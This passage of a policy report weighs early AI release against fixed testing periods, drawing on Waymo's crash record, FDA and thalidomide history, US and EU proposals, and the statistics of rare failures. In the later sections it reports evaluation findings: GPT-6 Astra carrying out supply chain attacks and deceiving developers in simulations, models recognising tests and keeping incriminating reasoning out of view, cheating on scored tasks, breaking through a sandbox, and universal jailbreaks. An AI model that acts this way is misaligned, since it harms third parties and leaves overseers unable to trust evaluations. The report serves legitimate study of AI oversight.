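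RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran for self-driving cars. The scenarios vary such things as how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people drive. In the first of the two, the cars go on sale in 2020, are 10% safer than human drivers, and become about 90% safer by 2035. They take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. Buyers then adopt them faster, within 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

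The early policy saved more lives over the long term under every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves explored, and over the short term under nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. One reason is an assumption that the cars improve faster when they drive more miles. Kalra herself thought that the right time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. (Her spouse was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the report.)

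For a model that is hard to test, the study's most important assumption is that the cars are already 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Kalra said that there was no accepted way of finding out whether they were. If the cars were instead 20% more dangerous, $r_t$ would be 1.2 and they would cause more deaths than human drivers until they improved. The study is a good argument against demanding near-perfection from a product known to be safer than the alternative, but a company that doesn't know whether its product is safer can't use the result without first doing some of the testing.

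### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since put large numbers of cars on the road. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The first figure implies about three serious crashes instead of about 58.

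It is harder to show that the cars became safer through use. A peer-reviewed study covering 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes over its first 170 million miles, and a 94% reduction over 220 million in its June update (Waymo, 2026). Serious crashes are so rare that one or two more or fewer could account for much of the rise from 92% to 94%. The reduction in all injury crashes stayed at 82% in the last three reports, while total mileage grew by about 60%. But Waymo was also adding to its data, including Atlanta for the first time in June, so a harder start in one city could have offset improvement in another.

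The record has other limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to reveal much about the cars' safety. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so by the $3/p$ rule a fleet would have to drive roughly 260 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than average, and Waymo has only just driven that far.

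Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a system is "safe enough" before release, and treats the crash figures as a later check on that decision. It also releases in stages. In July 2026 it was about to start employee-only driverless rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 people from an interest list, starting in February, before opening the service to everyone in August. Waymo's example supports releasing in steps after a serious attempt to show safety, and both Russell and OpenAI could reasonably cite it.

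### Whether AI failures would teach as much

Cars also make learning from use unusually easy. US law requires operators to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At the end of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 15 such crashes. If Waymo's cars had crashed as often as human drivers, that would have been clear within weeks.

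The AI harms that worry people most might be much rarer. If a model is on sale for two years and nobody uses it to cause a disaster, the company can be 95% confident only that the chance of a disaster was below about 12% a month. Two years without a disaster are therefore very weak evidence that the risk is small enough to accept.

AI failures can also stay hidden. Dnews reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organisations, and that it was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to find out how much had happened. A person who gets useful advice about a pathogen leaves even less evidence, because the conversation may look like a student's.

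A car crash injures a limited number of people, and the manufacturer can study it and repair every other car in the fleet. If the first clear sign that a model helps people make biological weapons is an epidemic, the developer may still be able to withdraw the model, but it will be too late for the people who catch the disease.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that they expect to learn from near misses, which are far more common than disasters. OpenAI blocked hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, and the persistence of its long-running model showed up on a coding benchmark before anything worse happened. For models whose risks may be unacceptable, the company says it might give access only to trusted users, or release tools and other things the AI has made while keeping the AI itself internal.

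This is a fair reply for failures that grow gradually out of smaller ones and that somebody is watching for. It doesn't help much with the case that worried Cohen and colleagues, a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape control, because such a model would produce no near misses. Events in 2026 also weaken the assumption that progress comes in small steps. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said "we're in a different league now". OpenAI's older models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but the new one spent an hour getting through it.

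### Who agrees to be the test population

Learning from use exposes people to faults that the developer hasn't found yet. Volunteers in a drug trial hear about the risks, can leave when they like, and usually have a committee watching over them that can stop the trial. A customer at least chooses to try a new AI model, but the owner of a company that the model breaks into didn't choose to use it and might never have heard of it.

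Altman says that the world should accept some bad things, but many of the people who will bear the harm won't share much of the gain, and he runs the company that earns the revenue. Accepting those harms may still be worthwhile, but these are reasons for someone else to make the decision.

One answer is that no technology has ever had the consent of everyone it puts at risk. Nobody asked each pedestrian before allowing cars on the road, and people who would have benefited from an earlier release didn't consent to the delay either. Waymo's record seems to support this answer, because people who never agreed to share the street with its cars seem to be better off. Pedestrian injury crashes were 93% lower than with human drivers. When a release lowers the risk to bystanders, their lack of consent is a much weaker objection.

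No AI company has comparable figures for people who don't use its models. A hospital whose records are stolen doesn't benefit when a stranger programs faster, though it might benefit from better security software. Elected governments could consent on everyone's behalf, as they do when they license cars and medicines. But they would first need to know roughly what risk they were accepting, so they would have to ask for evidence before the release.

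## The case for a fixed testing period

A government that asks for evidence before a release can announce in advance how long it will wait. Under a fixed testing period, evaluators get a set time with the finished model, say 30 days, and then the company or the government decides based on whatever evidence exists. The difficulty of testing justifies a delay, but not a longer delay for a harder test. The company with the new coding model would have a decision on day 30, even if the laboratory study were still recruiting volunteers.

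A fixed testing period needs a criterion for release as well as an end date. Two people could agree on 30 days and still disagree about whether an unfinished study is a reason to release the model or withhold it. They would also need a rule for what happens if nobody decides in time.

### The advantages of a known end date

Companies can plan around a delay if they know how long it will last. After President Trump signed an executive order on AI security in June 2026, the law firm Skadden's client note *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow up to 30 days for government access. That month, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.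 The executive order doesn't limit how long such a suspension can last. By August, lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

A fixed period can also treat rivals equally. Suppose one company finishes its model on 1 March and a competitor finishes a similar one on 20 March. If only the first company waits 30 days, it releases on 31 March, 11 days after its competitor. If both wait, the first company still releases 19 days ahead. A company therefore loses much less of its competitive position by waiting when its rivals must wait too, though it can still lose ground to developers abroad whom the rule doesn't cover.

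A fixed testing period also protects against endless review. Reviewers can always think of another test, and even honest ones have a reason to ask for it. If they clear a model that later does harm, they will probably be blamed, but hardly anyone will notice the good that a delayed model would have done. A deadline forces them to start with the tests most likely to change the decision.

### Who bears the risk of an unfinished test

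The default on expiry determines what happens to a release if the review period ends without a decision. This default may be the most important part of the rule when a test is hard, because the test will often be unfinished on the last day.

| Default | What happens after day 30 | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Release on expiry** | The company may sell the model | The people whom a dangerous model could harm |
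| **Hold on expiry** | The company waits until the reviewer decides | The company and its customers, if the model is safe |
| **Extension for cause** | The reviewer gets more time by giving an accepted reason | The company and its customers during the extension, then whoever the final default exposes |

If a company may release its model when the testing period expires, it has a reason to answer the reviewer's questions slowly. A model could also go on sale before its review is finished because the reviewing agency has a backlog. Requiring the company to hold the model until the review is finished removes both problems but loses most of the appeal of a fixed period, since a reviewer who faces no penalty for lateness can keep a model off the market indefinitely. In practice this comes close to Russell's rule that the company must wait for evidence of safety.

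Extension for cause is meant to allow only useful delays. A volunteer study due to report on day 50 would justify 20 more days, but a wish for more certainty would not, because that reason applies to any model. Someone still has to judge the reasons, and the law needs to limit the number of extensions, or the review could again go on forever. When the last extension runs out, someone still has to choose between releasing the model and holding it.

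### The 30-day rule for drug trials

American drug law combines these defaults. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal test results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives this application, or earlier if the agency agrees, unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

The FDA can order a hold because a first trial in humans would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, or because the application contains too little information to assess the risk. The agency therefore doesn't need to prove that the drug is dangerous. After a hold, the company must correct the deficiencies. The FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days of a complete response, but the trial no longer goes ahead by default and can't start until the agency lifts the hold.

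Suppose the coding model went through the same procedure. The company submits its quick test results, and on day 20 a reviewer notices that nobody has measured whether the model helps untrained people in a biology laboratory. If the reviewer can order a hold for missing information, the company has to supply that study or other convincing evidence. If the reviewer must instead show that the model is dangerous, the company can sell it on day 30. The company can sell it under either rule if nobody reads the file.

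The comparison is limited because a company can take the FDA's silence as permission only for a trial, which at first usually involves a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's express approval, however long the review takes.

New drugs could once go on sale without express approval too. Under a 1938 law, an application to market a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the government objected or postponed the date, to no later than 180 days after filing. In September 1960 the FDA gave a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and told the company its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, a new 60-day period began. She had still not approved it when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe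 birth defects in late 1961. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, and that October Congress required the FDA to expressly approve new drugs before they could be sold.

Kelsey did roughly what supporters of a fixed period want to prevent, restarting the clock again and again while the company complained, and she was right. One famous success doesn't show that open-ended review is better on average. But it does show how much release on expiry depends on a reviewer who has the time and nerve to object, and on a rule that lets missing evidence count as an objection. (The company had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, so the delay didn't prevent all the harm.)

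Drug law is a better precedent for letting an AI company begin a limited release when the testing period expires than for letting it begin a general release. The coding company might start selling to fifty vetted customers on day 30 if nobody objected, but need an explicit decision before selling to everyone.

### The American order and bills

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets a maximum period rather than a minimum. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". The period therefore comes before a limited release, and the general release might follow much later. The framework applies only to models that the director of the National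 Security Agency (NSA) designates for their advanced hacking abilities. A coding model might qualify, but the framework would not require anyone to test its abilities in biology.

The order is in force, but it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The order itself gives the government no power to stop a release, even if the 30 days end without a result or with an alarming one. A company can also decline to take part. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

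Bargaining seems to have influenced the choice of 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

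The order has also provided less predictability than a published rule would. An official said in August that the administration had finalised the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a mandatory version, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, or before deploying it after a substantial change, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with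 chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA could extend the review only once, by another 30 days.

Under the Act, if the NSA completes its review on time and recommends changes, the company generally has to make them before it can deploy the model. If the review isn't finished by the deadline, the company may deploy anyway. This protects companies from an idle agency, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the agency was busy. It also matters a lot whether the deadline is paused while the NSA waits for a company's answer, because otherwise the company can gain by answering late.

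Other Senate bills would penalise companies that skip the process. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 21 July, would make developers register frontier models and give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk, developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At that minimum rate, the fines would take more than 13 years to reach the $500 million that the company in the earlier example expected to earn. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to requiring developers to hold back a model. It would prohibit anyone from deploying a model until they had met its duties to provide information and cooperate, however long that took, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

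Politico revealed Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to CNA, the bill would let the government block a model only if severe harm was foreseeable and imminent. Severe harm means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing their assessment, but this rule sets no deadline for the assessment itself.

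For a danger that is hard to test, this comes close to release by default. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that harm was foreseeable and imminent, and an unfinished laboratory study of volunteers would rarely show that. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Senate negotiators were considering a broader power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in court. While the case was pending, the model could stay on sale under Anthropic's draft, but under the senators' draft it would presumably stay blocked unless a court intervened.

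None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was already reworking it. The terms of any of these bills could change a great deal.

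### The EU Code's time for evaluators

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign its safety and security chapter to giving evaluation teams adequate time to design, run and analyse their tests. An appendix gives at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as an example of adequate time for most serious risks and test methods. This is close to the American figure, but it is a minimum for ordinary cases, and a new or complicated test may need longer.

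The Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a company that can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the second exception, a company may go ahead without independent evaluators if it can't find any because too few people can run the test.

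When the 20 days end, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand, and doesn't need official approval to release the model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Code is optional and that a company can show it complies with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on these models by demanding information or access and by ordering recalls. A company that cut its testing short could therefore face consequences after the release.

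### When the period is too short or nobody uses it

One objection is that 30 days is too short for some of the most important tests. The laboratory study takes several months, so evaluators could not complete it in time if they had to wait for the company's finished model before starting. They might instead spend the month on quick tests with predictable results, and the company could then advertise that its model had been through government review.

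Supporters can reply that the period is for checking evidence, and that the company can gather some of it beforehand. The FDA can review a trial application in 30 days because the company has already done its animal studies, which may have taken much longer. An AI company could likewise begin the laboratory study on an early version of its model and bring the results to the reviewer. This is a good reply if the reviewer can reject an incomplete file. Otherwise the company has little reason to begin the study early, since it can sell the model on day 30 either way.

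Starting early also poses a technical problem. A drug is the same molecule in the animal study and the first human trial, but developers often keep training an AI model until shortly before release. If the final version is much more capable, a reassuring result from an earlier version may no longer apply. The company could finish the model sooner and leave it unchanged during the study, but the finished model would then wait longer for release, with part of that wait coming before the official testing period.

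A government can also let the period lapse because it has too few staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for work such as developing benchmarks. It also warns that reviews could miss risks if developers decline to take part or the period is too short. Suppose companies submit 30 models and major updates a year, and each occupies a team for 30 days. One team can handle about 12 a year, so two teams would leave about six without a full review. If the rules allow release once the period expires, those six would be released anyway.

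Gottheimer thinks private evaluators can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. A more promising remedy is to charge AI companies fees. Drug manufacturers have paid fees since 1992 that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide by set dates. Fees would make a testing period less likely to run out before the government finishes, although an agency that depends on the industry for its budget may become too eager to please it.

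Money doesn't remove the pressure of a deadline either. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a target date with drugs it approved at other times. Manufacturers were more likely to withdraw the first group later for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data. The FDA didn't automatically approve a drug when it missed a target date, so if the effect is real, it came from the pressure to decide on time. Reviewers of AI models would face more pressure under the American AI Security Act, because if they decided late, their recommendations might no longer block the release.

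Extensions can relieve some of this pressure when a test has a known end date. A reviewer waiting for a laboratory study that ends on day 50 can ask for 20 more days and explain how the result would affect the decision. An extension is much harder to justify for a test that nobody has invented, or for a model that may be hiding its abilities, because the reviewer can't say when there will be an answer or whether longer testing would produce one.

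## How much longer testing reveals

People who would hold a model back and people who would test it for a fixed period both expect more time to produce better evidence. If it doesn't, the company and its customers bear the delay without learning more about whether the model is safe.

### The time evaluators have had

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025, which cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says that testers sometimes had less than a week. They were testing o3, which OpenAI released that month. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some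 of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. Within a few days, testers could have found a similarly well-hidden capability in o3 only by luck.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. That is a fair answer for tests that a computer can run and score, but a weaker one for tests that need outside experts and a version of the model specially trained on dangerous material. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this work only on older, less capable models.

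The evaluation nonprofit METR said it tested o3 "in a relatively short time". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had used only simple scaffolds, the tools and instructions that let a model act on its own, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. METR added that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

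According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators were still complaining in July 2026 that they now had days with a model instead of weeks. Several groups often had to share a single connection with capped usage. Costs had risen too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed many of these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

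The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how much testing took place. A team with 30 days and a tight cap may complete fewer runs than a team with three days and no cap.

### What a clean record rules out

The $3/p$ rule also works in reverse. If evaluators see no failures in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

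$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

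These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a company that has seen its model behave well 300 times can't rule out a million failures a day. It may decide to accept that uncertainty if the failure is a rude answer, but it probably can't if the failure is a break-in at another company.

By the same formula, the returns to waiting shrink quickly. At a steady pace of testing, a second week halves the upper bound, but a tenth week lowers it by only a tenth. Evaluators can get the same improvement by running more trials at once. Three million runs take more than four years under a cap of 2,000 a day, but only 15 days at 200,000 a day. For rare failures, evaluators should usually ask for a higher cap before asking for a longer delay.

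All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. If evaluators run ten prompts 30 times each, they have 300 runs but have learned about only ten situations.

### Predicting rare failures from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for a way around this limit. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, whereas they estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful answer. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 still has about a 0.1% chance of producing one. Researchers can calculate even a tiny probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, without waiting for that answer to appear.

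The most dangerous prompts matter most, and a larger sample will usually contain worse ones. Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues transform it into a score, $\psi_n = -\ln(-\ln p_n)$, and find that for large $n$ the scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

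For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 draws out a harmful answer once in $10^6$ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A company that had tested only 1,000 prompts would have seen nothing alarming but would have good reason to expect trouble after release.

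Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they underestimated the danger of the worst prompt about a third of the time. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

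The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts after release. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's responses, who are the ones a company worries about most. They checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They think the line can be extended that far, but nobody has confirmed it.

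Within those limits, the method can shorten the wait considerably. It also gives a company a reason to start with a small release, since its first customers' conversations would be a more realistic sample than testers' prompts.

### Where more work has found more

Some faults take skilled people time to find, even with extensive automated testing. In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The team had early access and later attacked the released product too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws and at first thought the product's design prevented attackers from exploiting them. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about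 half the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long it takes to find "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time its specialists needed rose from minutes to several hours, about 40-fold, between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The specialists found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A tester who stopped after an hour would therefore have wrongly passed the later model.

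Letting a model use more computing power during a test can have a similar effect. AISI reports that raising the computing limit changes the model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that fails when it has to stop after an hour may succeed if it can keep working overnight.

Building a test sometimes takes longer than running it. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened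 cyber range* (2026).

Evaluators could have run this test several times in a week with GPT-6 Astra, but AISI published the result on 1 December, almost three months after the model's release. OpenAI had already placed the model at its highest level of hacking ability, so the late result did not overturn the company's own assessment. Evaluators can build a test like Zero Energy before the model to be tested exists, so steady funding between releases would help them more than a few extra days before each one.

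The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI treats the results as a minimum, because better tools or a larger budget might have improved them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a version of the laboratory study that the company with the new coding model is considering. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of virology tasks after being randomly assigned to use either AI models or only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges decide who had succeeded. Earlier hands-on studies involved ten people or fewer, or lasted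 only a short time.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

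The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. A rough calculation from the nine successes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with AI having raised the completion rate by up to about five percentage points, from 6.6% to nearly 12%. To rule out a rise of two points, the researchers would have needed about 760 people in each group. The trial supports a more modest claim than the UK government made two months earlier, when it wrote that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach.

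The study appeared in February 2026, about eight months after it began and six months after the last session. By then companies had released newer models, and the result might not apply to them. A company that ran its own trial could act on the first analysis without waiting for publication, so it might need to hold its model for four months rather than eight. Even then, the trial could produce nine successes and leave people disagreeing about what they meant.

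### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI published a study of how the model behaves when it gets stuck. AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a complete supply chain attack, inserting harmful code into software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks were outside the exercise AISI had set, and Astra sometimes used fake identities to deceive the software's developers. The simulation kept real systems from being harmed.

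OpenAI knew about the behaviour before it released Astra, although the later report was published afterwards. AISI had tested Astra before the release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, includes an early result. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The early and later figures may come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that the problem was growing. The later report added the comparison with older models.

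This failure occurred in 12% of runs, so 25 runs would have about a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. But someone first had to think of the test, and AISI did so because other models had recently attacked real software projects in this way. AISI says that finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains an urgent and open problem.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra had behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company used each model to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried it. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can behave better than its predecessor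 in most situations and worse in one. If OpenAI had run its own tests for another month, it would probably have become more confident that Astra behaved better than Sol.

Companies can also find this kind of problem themselves. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

### When the model recognises the test

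AISI could not tell how much Astra's behaviour depended on realising it was in a simulation. Astra often considered the possibility in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before doing things they shouldn't have. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage while believing it was being tested.

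On 3 September AISI was running further experiments on this question. On 28 September it still named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, so more than three weeks of extra work had not settled the question.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In 41.1% of samples at one setting, and 50.6% at a setting that allowed more reasoning, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the first setting was 27.7%. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when Apollo explained the harm that false data would cause. By the $3/n$ rule, the second result would put the failure rate with that explanation below about one in 6,700. Yet Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence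 either way, because the evaluators had so little time and the model so often recognised the test.

Partial awareness would matter little if evaluators could identify the affected runs. If a model recognises a test in a fraction $r$ of runs and behaves normally in the rest, discarding the affected runs raises the upper bound from $3/n$ to $3/(n(1-r))$. If half of Apollo's 20,000 runs were discarded, the bound would still be about one in 3,300. OpenAI did something similar with its replayed coding tasks. After it excluded those in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

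But evaluators can discard only the runs in which the model writes down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. A model might therefore recognise a test without leaving any sign. If it does so in every run that matters, $r$ is 1 and no number of runs will help.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replays of real work, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6% of cases, far less often than in Apollo's exercises. But Sol did so in only 2.8% of the same cases, so evaluators may have to keep improving their tests to keep them as effective as they are now. Hiding every clue is hard. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that it had placed in a closed test environment, with precautions against this problem. The agent still identified AISI by name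 and worked out who one of its human operators was.

Cheating raises a different difficulty, because evaluators have to decide what counts as a success. A model that gets the answer by breaking into the scoring system has not done the task it was set, but it may have shown a more worrying ability. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. More runs would make each figure more precise, but they would not show which one to use. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

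Barnett and Thiergart doubt that more thorough testing alone can solve these problems. One proposed remedy for a model that deliberately underperforms is to train it on examples of the task until it shows what it can do. They point out that people must supply those examples, so the method fails for any skill that humans lack. Another proposal is to give the model a chance to misbehave when it appears that nobody is watching, but good behaviour may only mean that the model has recognised the test. This is a strong argument against treating a long clean record as proof of safety. Extra time can still be useful, since CAISI's team found a working attack by continuing to test.

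### Data that would settle the question

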